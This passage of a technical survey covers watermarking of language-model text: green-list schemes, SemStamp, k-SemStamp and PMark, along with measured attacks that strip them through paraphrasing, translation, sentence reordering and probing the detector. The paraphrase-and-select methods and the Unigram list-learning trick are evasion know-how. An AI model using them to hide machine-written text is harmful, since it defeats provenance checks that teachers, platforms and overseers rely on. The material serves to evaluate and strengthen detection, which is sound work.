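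| DIPPER setting | Green-list watermark detected | DetectGPT | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paraphrase | 100% | 70.3% | – |
| L = 20 | 97.1% | 28.7% | 99.2% |
| L = 40 | 85.8% | 15.4% | 98.4% |
| L = 60 | 68.9% | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| L = 60, O = 60 | 57.2% | 4.6% | 94.3% |

With the larger OPT-13B, the strongest paraphrasing setting lowered watermark detection from 99.9% to 52.8%. Detectors that don't rely on a watermark did far worse. Even before paraphrasing, DetectGPT caught only 14.3% of OPT-13B's texts, and OpenAI's classifier caught 11.3%.

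However, a 1% false positive rate is lenient for a watermark. It corresponds to a z-score threshold of about 2.3, well below the usual 4. If the scores of the paraphrased texts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a detection rate of 57% at the 2.3 threshold would fall to about 7% at 4. With a wider spread, more texts would score above 4, but they would still be a small minority.

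Sadasivan and colleagues, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, paraphrased watermarked text up to five times, feeding each output back into the paraphraser. They used 1,000 passages of about 300 tokens, which OPT-13B had written as continuations of news articles. At a 1% false positive rate, one round with DIPPER lowered the detection rate from 99.8% to 80.7%, and one round with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, an ordinary chat model prompted to paraphrase, lowered it to 54.6%. Two rounds lowered it below 50% in every setting, and five rounds of DIPPER lowered it below 20%.

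Repeated paraphrasing lowers quality somewhat. Crowd workers rated 70% of all the DIPPER paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving the content, and 61% of those from the fifth round. For grammar and general quality, 89% of all the paraphrases received a 4 or 5. The facts mostly survived. A model that answered 97% of questions correctly from a set of original passages still answered 95.5% correctly from versions that DIPPER had rewritten five times. This loss of quality may matter to someone placing a fake news article but hardly to a spammer.

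Results from a fixed rewriter can be far from the worst case. In a further test with OPT-1.3B, Sadasivan and colleagues used the same rewriter but kept whichever of the five versions of each passage had the lowest detector score. The detection rate fell from 99.8% to 4.0%. This selection requires access to the detector.

### How evidence accumulates with length

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), who invented the green-list watermark, replied in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* that these studies tested texts that were too short. They argue that a paraphrase nearly always reuses some names, long words and phrases from the original, so a little of the signal remains, and longer texts contain more of it.

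Suppose that after rewriting, the share of green tokens is γ(1 + ε) instead of γ, where ε measures what is left of the watermark. A text of T tokens then has γεT more green tokens than expected. Dividing this excess by the standard deviation, √(Tγ(1 − γ)), gives

z = ε √(γT / (1 − γ))

so the score grows with the square root of the length. Solving for T gives the length at which the expected score reaches a given z:

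T = z²(1 − γ) / (γε²)

To test the watermark against determined opponents, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked answers from Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA. The students had to keep the meaning and length, and the three best could win $100 gift certificates. The students removed more of the watermark than either GPT-3.5 or DIPPER did, but the detector could still recognise their texts after about 800 tokens on average, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

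That rate corresponds to a z of about 4.26. With the study's γ of 0.25, the formula gives an ε of 0.26, so about 31.5% of the tokens in the rewritten texts were green, compared with 25% by chance. At 200 tokens, the same share gives a z of 2.1, which about one in sixty unwatermarked texts would reach. A more thorough rewrite that halved ε would raise the required length from 800 tokens to 3,200. If a rewrite keeps none of the original sequences, ε is zero and the watermark can't be detected at any length.

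Rewriters can also shorten the text. GPT-3.5 often summarised long passages instead of paraphrasing them, reducing 1,000-token texts to about 300 tokens. Even if ε stayed the same, the shorter length would cut the score by 45%.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues report AUROCs for machine paraphrases above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600, compared with more than 0.999 before the attack. The watermarked text came from LLaMA-7B with δ = 2 and h = 1. These figures conflict less with those of the two earlier studies than they seem to. If human and paraphrased scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to a detection rate of about 20% at a 1% false positive rate, and an AUROC of 0.95 to about 50%. Krishna and colleagues' 57% would fit an AUROC slightly above 0.95. The studies disagree mainly about use, because an 800-token answer may be long enough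 for detection after paraphrasing, but a product review or social media post is too short. Sadasivan and colleagues found that after repeated paraphrasing, detection on texts of 50 or 100 tokens was close to guessing.

### Searching a record of past outputs

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence against paraphrasing that uses a stored log of the model's past outputs. The detector finds the logged output most similar to the text and flags the text if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A paraphrase should still match its source because the meaning is largely the same. Krishna and colleagues argue that matching by meaning also avoids Sadasivan and colleagues' theoretical limit on detectors, because a database search works equally well however human the model's writing becomes.

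They compared two ways of measuring similarity, a neural model of meaning and BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words. BM25 did better. In a database of 3,000 answers by GPT-3.5, it found the source of 96.2% of the most heavily paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 38.1% caught by OpenAI's classifier. With 15 million stored texts, it recognised 97.3% of paraphrases of machine-written book passages and 80.4% of paraphrases of Wikipedia-style text. It needs about 50 tokens to work well, and with 20 it found fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases.

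Real databases would be much larger. Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT, with about 2 billion visits a month in 2023, produced a trillion tokens, or 5 terabytes of text, each month. Storage on this scale is cheap, and a search that would take 130 seconds on a laptop is easy to divide among many machines. Accuracy is a more serious concern, because a larger database holds more texts that resemble any given human one. Growth from 1 million to 15 million entries lowered detection by 1 percentage point for the book passages but by 9.6 points for the Wikipedia-style text. If detection of the Wikipedia-style text kept falling at the same rate for each tenfold increase in entries, it would be down to about 63% after one month of ChatGPT's output. Krishna and colleagues are more optimistic and expect better search methods to help.

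Krishna and colleagues suggest reducing the privacy risk that Aaronson saw in such a log by limiting access to trusted users such as teachers, giving only yes-or-no answers and restricting the number of queries. The method recognises only the provider's own output, so a teacher would need every major provider to keep a database and answer queries. Even then, the databases would lack texts from open models, which people run on their own computers. A watermark added by the provider's server would also be missing from those texts. Models sometimes reproduce human texts from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address. The database would then contain these texts, and the method would flag the originals unless the provider also searched the training data.

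Later tests revealed weaknesses in the search itself. When Sadasivan and colleagues paraphrased the texts five times, the share detected fell from nearly all to below about 60%, although the database held only 1,000 machine-written passages. They also showed that someone could discredit a student's essay by asking the model to paraphrase it. The paraphrase goes into the database, and the detector then flags the student's original as a near match. This worked every time in their experiment.

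Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared the watermark with the database search on passages that were 1,000 tokens long before the attack. Against GPT-3.5 and DIPPER, the database search did at least as well as the watermark. The watermark did better when they pasted pieces of machine text into a longer human document, because the human text made the whole document less similar to anything in the database. A provider can run both, but the database would provide most of the protection against paraphrasing.

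### Benchmarks and newer rewriters

Early watermark benchmarks such as WaterBench and WaterJudge measure mainly how detectable a watermark is and how much it harms the text, according to *A Survey of Text Watermarking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023). *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) added resistance to tampering. Its benchmark has a model write 296 texts (book reports, stories and fake news articles) of up to 1,024 tokens each, then modifies a third of them by swapping words, inserting synonyms and typos, paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 or DIPPER, and translating into French or Russian and back. The best scheme was a green list, which needed a median of 60 tokens for detection in unaltered text, but paraphrasing with GPT-3.5 removed half of its watermarks.

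The benchmark counts a watermark as detected at a p-value of 0.02, which would flag one human text in fifty, so the other half survived only by a loose standard. Piet and colleagues left out attackers who query the detector. They accept that a sophisticated attack can defeat any scheme but argue that a student who cheats to save time won't bother with one. Leaving out these attackers is reasonable for classroom use, but it makes the benchmark a poor guide to how watermarks would hold up against organised propaganda.

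Measured resistance to paraphrasing depends strongly on what counts as removing the watermark. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) ran 100 prompts through three watermarking schemes and attacked the outputs with synonyms, translation and two small paraphrasers, BART and Pegasus. They concluded that Unigram, which uses a single green list at every position (h = 0), was the most resistant scheme, with Pegasus removing its watermark from only 23% of texts. But they counted a removal only when z fell below 0, and about a third of unwatermarked texts would not meet that criterion either. No Unigram text scored above 3.54 after Pegasus, so the detector would have missed all of them at the usual threshold of 4.

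Ng and colleagues' results for SynthID-Text also change with a more ordinary threshold. Unwatermarked texts had an average score of 0.501 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would be near 0.522. After synonym replacement the average was 0.510, which implies that about 91% of texts would escape detection, compared with the 11% removal rate they reported. The attack is crude, though, since it raised the number of grammatical errors from about 2 per text to 24. The remaining scheme encodes a digital signature in the text, which anyone can verify without a secret key. Every attack, including swapping a few words, broke it every time.

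Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use stronger rewriters and report detection rates at a fixed false positive rate. *WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) tests a watermark for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. The method trains three experts to favour green tokens, so the watermark remains even if someone steals the model and runs it on another server. To check a text, the owner replays it through the model and counts green tokens only where one of the three experts was active. In the paraphrasing test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rewrote each 300-token text once. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, detection fell from 95.3% to 34.9% for OLMoE and from 91.6% to 57.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

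This experiment has two controls that many others lack. te Lintelo and colleagues paraphrased unwatermarked texts in the same way, and the detector flagged at most 1.1% of them, so paraphrasing itself caused few, if any, false alarms. They also compared meanings on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. The paraphrases scored 0.63 against their originals, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored 0.13. But the watermark may be unusually vulnerable to paraphrasing, because new words change which experts are active as well as which tokens are green.

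*OpenMarkX* (2025) also trains a watermark into an open model. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 32% of 200-token texts after Qwen3.5-9B rewrote them once and 17% after three rounds. The rates for an earlier method of training a green list into a model were 25% and 12%. *DMark* (2025) adapts the green list to diffusion language models, which don't have to write from left to right. With its best version, the detector caught 72.6% of texts after paraphrasing by DIPPER at its mildest setting and 51.2% after paraphrasing by GPT-5-nano.

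The most direct comparison gives little evidence that newer rewriters have made watermarks weaker. *VOW* (2026) describes a green-list watermark that an outside organisation can check without showing its text to the key holder. Its experiment used the same paraphrasing prompt with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.6 Luna. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, VOW's detector caught fewer than 10% of the texts after either rewriter, at every context width tested. When synonyms replaced 30% of the eligible words instead, VOW at its default width and the standard green-list schemes still caught more than 85% of sufficiently long texts. None of the schemes remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing. A context width of h = 1 kept the clearest trace and h = 4 kept almost none, as the edit experiments in *Three Bricks* would suggest.

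The green-list schemes in this test also had lower AUROCs after GPT-3.5 paraphrasing than Kirchenbauer and colleagues had reported for the same rewriter. The difference must come from something other than the rewriter's strength, such as the watermarked model, its settings or the prompts. Te Lintelo and colleagues' results also show how much the model matters, since the same rewriter left 35% of one model's texts detectable and 57% of another's. A detection rate after paraphrasing applies to a particular combination of model, watermark, text length and rewriter, and may not hold when any of them changes.

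Identifying the user is even harder than detecting the watermark, because the detector must recover a whole message instead of a yes or no. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) protects the message with a code that tolerates some errors. It reports better resistance to deletions and light paraphrasing, but stronger rewrites remain a problem.

Lower detection rates also make each alarm less trustworthy. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a platform that screens a million documents, of which 1,000 carry the watermark. A detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest raises 900 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If paraphrasing lowered the detection rate to 35%, the detector would raise only 350 correct alarms and still 999 false ones, so about three in four alarms would be wrong.

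### Translation

Translating a text into another language and back changes it less than paraphrasing does, because many of the original words return. In Ng and colleagues' tests, a round trip through French, German or Spanish lowered Unigram's average z-score from 8.4 to between 6.0 and 6.5, still far above the usual threshold. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of watermark, one the model adds because its prompt tells it to. A round trip through French lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.06, while one round of paraphrasing lowered it by 0.10 to 0.13.

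The order of the translation steps matters a great deal, however. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) describes an attack in which the user translates the prompt, for example from English into Chinese, and then translates the model's watermarked Chinese answer into English. This generalizes Aaronson's example of the French essay. The watermark was in the choice and sequence of Chinese tokens, none of which appear in the English text, so for an ordinary green list, the share of green tokens should fall to about chance level, however long the text is. In a round trip that starts in English, by contrast, some of the original English sequences come back.

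Some watermarks are designed to survive translation. *Cross-Lingual Summarization as a Black-Box Watermark Removal Attack* (Ganesan, 2025) tested one of them, XSIR, on 300 texts per language. Its AUROC was 0.827 after paraphrasing and 0.823 after the attack with a translated prompt, using Chinese. When Ganesan translated and summarised the watermarked text, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. Part of that drop may come from the summary alone. In the study of watermarks added on instruction, summarising a text and expanding it again in the same language lowered the AUROC to 0.597 for one type of watermark, although it was 0.757 and 0.887 for the other two. Summarising also discards content, so this attack suits people who need only the main points.

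People can remove a watermark without knowing that it exists. *Evaluating the Robustness and Accuracy of Text Watermarking Under Real-World Cross-Lingual Manipulations* (2025) points out that ordinary users may prompt a model in one language, translate the answer and then edit it. A student who thinks in Spanish but has to submit work in English might do this.

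## SemStamp: a watermark on the meaning of sentences

*SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) puts the watermark in the meaning of each sentence, which a good paraphrase should preserve, rather than in the choice of tokens. The method doesn't change the token probabilities. The model writes a whole sentence, and the server checks whether the key allows that meaning at that point in the text. If it doesn't, the model writes another. A detector with the key later counts how many sentences have an allowed meaning.

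### From a sentence to a region

SemStamp uses a neural network called an encoder to convert each sentence into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in this case. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. SemStamp then divides the space of embeddings into regions by locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to give similar inputs the same short code.

SemStamp uses the version from Charikar's *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (2002). The provider draws d random vectors once and keeps them. For each new embedding, it computes the dot product with every random vector and records 1 if the product is positive and 0 otherwise. These d bits are the sentence's signature. Each random vector defines a plane through the origin, and its bit records which side of the plane the embedding is on. The d planes cut the space into 2^d regions, one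 for each signature.

A random plane separates two embeddings with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them in radians. All d bits therefore agree with probability

(1 − θ/π)^d

Two sentences 18 degrees apart have a 0.90 probability of sharing a signature with one plane and 0.73 with three. More planes make smaller regions, so a paraphrase is more likely to fall outside the original's region. Hou and colleagues found that 72% of real paraphrases kept the original's signature with three planes, 51% with eight and 34% with sixteen. If every paraphrase moved the embedding by the same angle, a rate of 72% with three planes would imply only 17% with sixteen. The measured rate is twice that, which suggests that some paraphrases barely move the embedding while others move it a long way. Hou and colleagues settled on three planes.

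### Generating watermarked text

The server builds the text one sentence at a time:

1. Compute the signature of the previous sentence. (For the first sentence, use the prompt.)
2. Read the signature as a number, multiply it by a large prime and seed a random number generator with the product. The generator picks a fraction γ of the regions as valid and blocks the others.
3. Have the model write a candidate for the next sentence, and compute its embedding.
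4. Accept the candidate if it lies in a valid region and clear of the region's borders, which means that its cosine with each of the d random vectors must exceed a margin m in absolute value. Otherwise discard it and return to step 3.
5. After a fixed number of failed tries, keep the last candidate anyway.

Drawing candidates until one meets a condition is called rejection sampling. The limit in step 5 stops the server from searching forever, but the sentence it keeps on reaching the limit may lie in a blocked region, and would then weaken the evidence that the text is watermarked.

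In the main experiments d is 3 and γ is 0.25, so two of the eight regions are valid at each step. Suppose the previous sentence's dot products are positive, negative and positive, so its signature is 101, or 5 in decimal. The generator, seeded with 5 times the prime, might pick regions 010 and 110 as valid. The first candidate lands in 011, so the server discards it. The second lands in 110, but the server discards it too because its cosine with the third random vector is −0.01, which is within the margin of 0.02. The third lands in 010 with all three cosines outside the margin, so the server adds it to the text. Its signature, 010, determines the valid regions for the next sentence.

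The margin protects sentences whose embeddings would otherwise lie so close to a border that a slight rewording could push them across. The encoder's training serves the same purpose. Hou and colleagues started from Sentence-BERT, a widely used encoder, and fine-tuned it on paraphrases that Pegasus had made of 8,000 news paragraphs. For each sentence s with a paraphrase t and an unrelated sentence t′, the training minimises

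max(0, 0.8 − cos(s, t) + cos(s, t′))

The loss is zero when the paraphrase's cosine similarity to the original exceeds the unrelated sentence's by at least 0.8. A paraphrase at 0.9 and an unrelated sentence at 0.3 still give a loss of 0.2, so training pulls the paraphrase closer to the original or pushes the unrelated sentence away. Fine-tuning and the margin both increased the share of sentences that kept their region after paraphrasing. The margin was necessary because fine-tuning alone did not keep the signatures stable enough.

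### How few units the detector counts

The detector needs the encoder, the random vectors and the prime, but not the language model or the prompt. It splits the text into sentences, uses each sentence to compute the valid regions for the next, and counts the sentences that fall in a valid region. In the detection procedure of *k-SemStamp* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up design, the first sentence serves only as a seed because no sentence precedes it in the text. The detector then computes the same z-score as for the green list, counting valid sentences instead of green tokens.

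Each test depends on the regions of a sentence and its predecessor, so a paraphrase that moves either one can make the test fail. Suppose each sentence stays in its region with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Both stay with probability 0.64, and the sentence still passes. With probability 0.16, only the sentence moves. One of the other seven regions is valid, so this adds 0.16/7, or about 0.02. With probability 0.2, the predecessor moves. The detector then uses an unrelated pair of valid regions, and the sentence passes by chance a quarter of the time, which adds 0.05. In total, about 71% of the scored sentences still count as valid.

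That is far above the 25% expected by chance, but a text contains many fewer sentences than tokens, which makes the normal approximation less accurate. If 6 of 10 scored sentences are valid, z is 2.6. The normal distribution gives this score a p-value of 0.005, while the exact binomial probability is 0.020, four times as high. *Three Bricks* found the same kind of error in green-list tests, but the gap is much smaller when they score hundreds of tokens.

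At a false positive rate of 1%, the binomial test requires 7 valid sentences out of 10. If an average of 71% of sentences stay valid after paraphrasing and the tests are independent, the detector catches about two thirds of the paraphrased texts. With 20 scored sentences, it requires 11 valid ones and catches about 96%. Neighbouring tests share a sentence, so the true detection rates would be somewhat lower. At the stricter rate of 1 in 100,000, a text with 10 scored sentences would be detected only if all 10 were valid.

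Hou and colleagues chose their thresholds by testing on human texts instead of using a formula. They tried values up to 6 and picked the one that the desired share of human texts exceeded. Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, re-tested SemStamp with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, and set thresholds on 1,024 unwatermarked news texts. They needed a z of 2.84 for a false positive rate of 1% and 2.12 for 5%, where the normal distribution would give 2.33 and 1.64. This kind of calibration corrects the rate for texts like those in the sample. But with samples of this size, the evidence for SemStamp comes from much looser thresholds than those used in the strictest tests of word-level watermarks.

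### The bigram paraphrase attack

To compare SemStamp with the green list under pressure, Hou and colleagues devised an attack that looks for the paraphrase with the fewest bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) in common with the original. It works on one sentence at a time:

1. Have a paraphraser produce many versions of the sentence. Pegasus and Parrot, another small paraphraser, each gave 25, and GPT-3.5 gave 10.
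2. Compare each version with the original using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and drop any version that scores more than 10% below the paraphraser's first choice. (For GPT-3.5, the version with the highest BERTScore takes the place of the first choice.)
3. Of the remaining versions, keep the one that shares the fewest bigrams with the original.

The attacker needs no key and no access to the detector. At a context width of 1, a green-list watermark survives only where pairs of adjacent tokens survive, so breaking up those pairs is the most direct way to remove it without seeing the lists. SemStamp doesn't specifically depend on word pairs. A paraphrase that shares few bigrams with the original may still have the same meaning, in which case its embedding hardly changes.

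This makes the attack a fair test of the green list but a mild one of SemStamp. An attacker who knew the watermark was in the meaning would choose the paraphrase whose embedding was furthest from the original's, as later studies did. Bigram selection has still become a standard test for meaning-based watermarks, and *PMark* (2025) and *DenMark* (2026) both use it.

The rule for preserving meaning is also loose. BERTScore was only slightly lower than with ordinary paraphrasing, for example 53.3 instead of 54.8 for GPT-3.5's rewrites of news texts with a green-list watermark. But in one of the paper's examples, a story about a fictitious Boeing space elevator, the Pegasus version chosen by the attack left out the name of the company's finance chief and changed a cost of "between $8 billion and $10 billion" to "as much as $10 billion". In another, it added a sentence about a police officer's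 leadership skills that matched nothing in the original. Someone who needs accurate text would have to check the result.

### Detection after sentence-by-sentence rewriting

The experiments used OPT-1.3B, which Hou and colleagues had fine-tuned to write shorter sentences. The model wrote about 200 tokens to continue each 32-token prompt, which came from news articles (RealNews), book summaries (BookSum) or informal Reddit posts (Reddit-TIFU). The analysis covered 1,000 random samples. Every paraphraser rewrote the text sentence by sentence, but GPT-3.5 was also given the preceding sentences as context. The table shows the share of watermarked news texts detected at a false positive rate of 1%.

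| Rewriting | Green list | SemStamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| Pegasus | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| Pegasus, bigram attack | 42.7% | 76.7% |
| Parrot | 31.5% | 56.2% |
| Parrot, bigram attack | 15.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 33.9% |
| GPT-3.5, bigram attack | 5.9% | 31.3% |

The green list is easier to detect in unaltered text, and the two methods are about equally detectable after ordinary Pegasus paraphrasing. SemStamp is easier to detect after paraphrasing by Parrot or GPT-3.5, and bigram selection reduces its detection rate far less. With Pegasus, selection cuts the green list's detection rate by 39 percentage points and SemStamp's by 7.

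SemStamp still misses about two thirds of the news texts that GPT-3.5 rewrites. It does better on the other two datasets, detecting 47.4% of the book summaries and 43.8% of the Reddit posts after the bigram attack with GPT-3.5. A modest drop in the probability that a sentence keeps its region is enough to produce such results. In the simplified calculation with ten scored sentences, lowering that probability from 0.8 to 0.69 cuts the detection rate from two thirds to one third.

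On the GPT-3.5 news texts, SemStamp and the green list have nearly the same AUROC (0.833 and 0.828), but SemStamp detects twice as many texts at a 1% false-positive rate. Its advantage is therefore greatest for a provider that wants few false alarms.

SemStamp may have done well against Pegasus partly because its encoder was trained on Pegasus paraphrases. But the green list, which involves no training on paraphrases, also did best against Pegasus and worst against GPT-3.5, so the order mostly reflects how much each paraphraser changes the text. Parrot and GPT-3.5 are better tests of whether the encoder's training helps against other paraphrasers, and SemStamp beat the green list on both.

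Unigram, another word-level watermark, did better than SemStamp on news texts after the bigram attack with Parrot, with an AUROC of 0.987 compared with 0.931. Hou and colleagues set it aside because it uses a single green list, which anyone who can query the detector can learn. For each token in the vocabulary, the attacker submits a text consisting only of that token repeated and notes whether the detector flags it. The case for SemStamp therefore depends on its resistance to learning attacks as well as to paraphrasing.

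### Results from later tests

The original paper reports a detection rate of 55.0% for SemStamp on book summaries rewritten by GPT-3.5, but *k-SemStamp*, a later paper from largely the same group, reports 45.6%. Each paper tested 1,000 texts, so random variation alone would rarely produce a gap this large, and some detail of the setup probably changed.

*AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), by another group, found wider gaps. It also used OPT-1.3B, on 500 texts from C4, the web collection that contains RealNews. At a false positive rate of 1%, SemStamp caught 84.2% of unaltered texts, 47.1% after Pegasus and 53.4% after Parrot. Compared with the original experiment, the Parrot figure is close, but the Pegasus figure is 37 points lower. The green list fell to 1.0% after Pegasus, compared with 82.1% in the original experiment. That difference is far too large to come from the choice of texts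 alone, and it makes the sizes of both watermarks' drops hard to compare across the papers. In both papers, SemStamp caught more paraphrased texts than the green list did.

Diaa and colleagues found a similar rate on unaltered text, 84.7%. Sentence length may partly explain the lower figures. The original experiment used a model trained to write short sentences, which gives the detector more sentences to check in the same number of tokens. Llama writes sentences of ordinary length, and Diaa and colleagues stopped it after 256 tokens.

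They also counted a removal attack as successful only if the text escaped detection and a judge model scored it at least 90% for preserving the content. By this standard, the most successful sentence-by-sentence attack with Pegasus or Parrot, with or without bigram selection, worked on 19.1% of the texts. Small paraphrasers seldom both removed the watermark and kept the content. Because the scores came from a language model rather than human readers, this result is evidence about one definition of a useful paraphrase.

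### What the watermark costs

SemStamp hardly affects how natural the text is, as measured by its perplexity under another language model. Average perplexity was 10.20 with SemStamp, 10.02 without a watermark and 12.17 with the green list. On book summaries, *k-SemStamp* reports a somewhat larger increase, from 11.89 to 12.49. Variety in wording and meaning also stayed close to that of unwatermarked text. Choosing sentences by region could also affect accuracy, which none of these measures tests.

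SemStamp's main drawback is the extra computation it requires. Hou and colleagues report that SemStamp generated an average of 13.8 candidates for each sentence it accepted, and that generation was 20.9 times slower than without a watermark. *k-SemStamp* gives 20.9 as the average number of candidates per accepted sentence on BookSum, so the reported 20.9-fold slowdown is probably a count of candidates and not a measured time.

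The margin causes most of the extra sampling. A margin of 0.02 is more than half the typical cosine between two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, which is about 0.036. If embeddings pointed in random directions, 42% of them would lie within the margin of any one plane, and 81% within the margin of at least one of the three. Only a quarter of the rest would be in a valid region, so the server would need about 21 candidates per sentence. The 81% figure agrees closely with the BookSum measurements in *k-SemStamp*, where the margin ruled out 80.7% of the candidates.

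Without a margin, four candidates should be enough on average, since one region in four is valid, but Hou and colleagues measured an average of 5.26. Candidates for the same sentence tend to resemble each other, so when the first lands in a blocked region, the next ones often do too.

The server can generate the candidates in parallel because they all continue the same text. This shortens the wait but takes more memory, and the server still does most of the extra computation. Diaa and colleagues averaged 8.8 candidates per sentence with Llama and a limit of 64, which is still a large increase in computation for a service with millions of users.

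The problem is worse for tasks with few acceptable answers. Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026), in *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, call it region collapse. They sampled 100 good outputs per setting and found an average cosine similarity of 0.97 between translations of the same text, compared with 0.59 between open-ended continuations. By Charikar's formula, two outputs with a cosine of 0.97 fall in the same one of eight regions about 78% of the time, compared with about 34% for a cosine of 0.59. If nearly all the good translations lie in a blocked region, the server must either accept a worse translation or return a sentence without the mark when it runs out of tries.

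In a test on translations of single German sentences, SemStamp's detector caught 73.7% of the watermarked translations, but only 59.5% of the texts it flagged carried the watermark. Region collapse only partly explains this result, because any sentence-level detector has almost nothing to count in such short texts. SemStamp suits stories and articles much better than translation.

### Limits that Hou and colleagues acknowledge

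Nobody had tried to reverse-engineer SemStamp when Hou and colleagues published it. They argue that this would be difficult because the encoder and the random vectors are secret. But the encoder from their experiments is now public, so a provider would have to train its own and keep it private. The rest of the secret is small, because with three planes the whole rule is a table of which of the eight regions may follow each region. More planes would enlarge the table but make the watermark easier to remove, since fewer paraphrases would keep their signatures.

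SemStamp also works less well when someone places machine text inside a longer human text. Suppose a document contains 10 watermarked sentences, all valid, and 30 human ones, of which a quarter are valid by chance. The detector counts 17.5 valid sentences on average, compared with 10 in a fully human document of the same length. The 10 watermarked sentences alone would have a z-score of 5.5, but the mixed document's is 2.7, just below the threshold of 2.84 that Diaa and colleagues needed for a false positive rate of 1%.

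SemStamp's most serious limitation is that reordering sentences weakens the watermark. Each sentence has to lie in a region that its predecessor made valid, and moving one sentence gives three sentences a new predecessor. If someone shuffles the whole text, the valid regions for nearly every sentence are unrelated to those it was chosen for, and the share of valid sentences falls back towards 25%. Splitting or merging sentences does similar damage, because the detector then computes embeddings for sentences that the server never checked.

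Deleting sentences also breaks the sequence. When Li and colleagues deleted a random 20% of the sentences, the detection rate fell to about 50%, even at a false positive rate of 5%. Hou and colleagues say that SemStamp was not built to withstand DIPPER, a paraphraser that can reorder sentences. Their experiments kept every sentence in place, so the detection rates in the table apply only to attackers who do the same.

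## Later meaning-based watermarks and rewriting across sentences

A chatbot asked to rewrite a text may reorder, split or merge its sentences, which is called paragraph-level paraphrasing. To withstand this, some later designs aim to remove SemStamp's link between neighbouring sentences, along with its heavy computation and its effect on what the model writes. Others go back to marking individual words, but choose which words to favour based on meaning.

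### Clusters in place of random planes

SemStamp's planes are placed without regard to where sentences lie in the embedding space. A plane can therefore cut through a dense group of similar sentences, so that a slight rewording pushes many of them into another region. In k-SemStamp, Hou and colleagues replaced the planes with clusters. They embedded the sentences of 8,000 paragraphs from one domain, such as news, and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to find eight cluster centres. Each new sentence belongs to the region of its nearest centre. The rest of the procedure is the same as SemStamp's, except for the margin: a candidate must now be closer to its own centre than to any other by 0.035 in cosine distance.

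k-SemStamp detected 55.5% of 200-token news texts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten sentence by sentence, compared with 33.9% for SemStamp, at a false positive rate of 1%. On book summaries, it detected 65.7%, compared with 45.6%. It also needed fewer candidates per accepted sentence on the book summaries (13.3 instead of 20.9) because the margin ruled out 42% of candidates instead of 81%. If candidates were independent and a quarter of the remaining ones were valid, k-SemStamp would need only about seven candidates per accepted sentence. The actual number is probably higher because clusters group similar candidates.

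These gains depend on knowing the domain in advance. When Hou and colleagues trained the encoder and clusters on news and tested them on book summaries, detection after paraphrasing with Parrot fell from 86.3% to 65.5%. With Pegasus, it fell from 94.1% to 78.2%, below the 89.7% for the green-list watermark. A general chatbot writes in every domain, so its provider would need either very broad clusters or a separate set for each domain and a way to choose the right set during detection.

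In a later comparison, k-SemStamp lost its advantage over SemStamp. Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026), in *SEMFIELD*, used the same general-purpose encoder for all the sentence-level watermarks they tested. On OPT-1.3B text paraphrased with Parrot, k-SemStamp detected 41.7% of texts and SemStamp 81.0%. k-SemStamp also had the lower average on the two other models. The missing domain training is a likely cause, though the comparison does not isolate its effect.

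### PMark: keeping the model's own distribution

Rejecting sentences by region changes what the model tends to write. Suppose the next sentence has a 70% chance of falling in region A and a 10% chance of falling in each of regions B, C and D, and the key makes one of the four valid. Each region is valid for a quarter of keys, and the output always comes from the valid one, so averaged over keys, A's share falls from 70% to 25% and each of the others rises from 10% to 25%. *PMark* proves that this distortion vanishes only if all regions are equally probable, which neither random planes nor fixed clusters can guarantee.

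PMark avoids the problem by drawing the border through the middle of the candidates themselves:

1. Have the model write an even number of candidates for the next sentence.
2. Compute the cosine between each candidate's embedding and a secret vector, and split the candidates at the median.
3. Keep the upper or the lower half, as a secret bit dictates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining candidates with further secret vectors, each at right angles to the others.
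5. Pick one of the survivors at random.

With 64 candidates and four vectors, four candidates remain. Every candidate is equally likely to be in the half that each bit selects, so each has the same chance of being chosen as it would without the watermark, averaged over the secret bits. The guarantee for Aaronson's scheme also holds on average over keys.

Each vector, called a channel, adds a separate yes-or-no test for each sentence. Ten sentences with four channels give the detector 40 tests instead of ten, which partly makes up for the small number of sentences in a text. But a paraphrase that moves a sentence's embedding can change the results in several channels at once.

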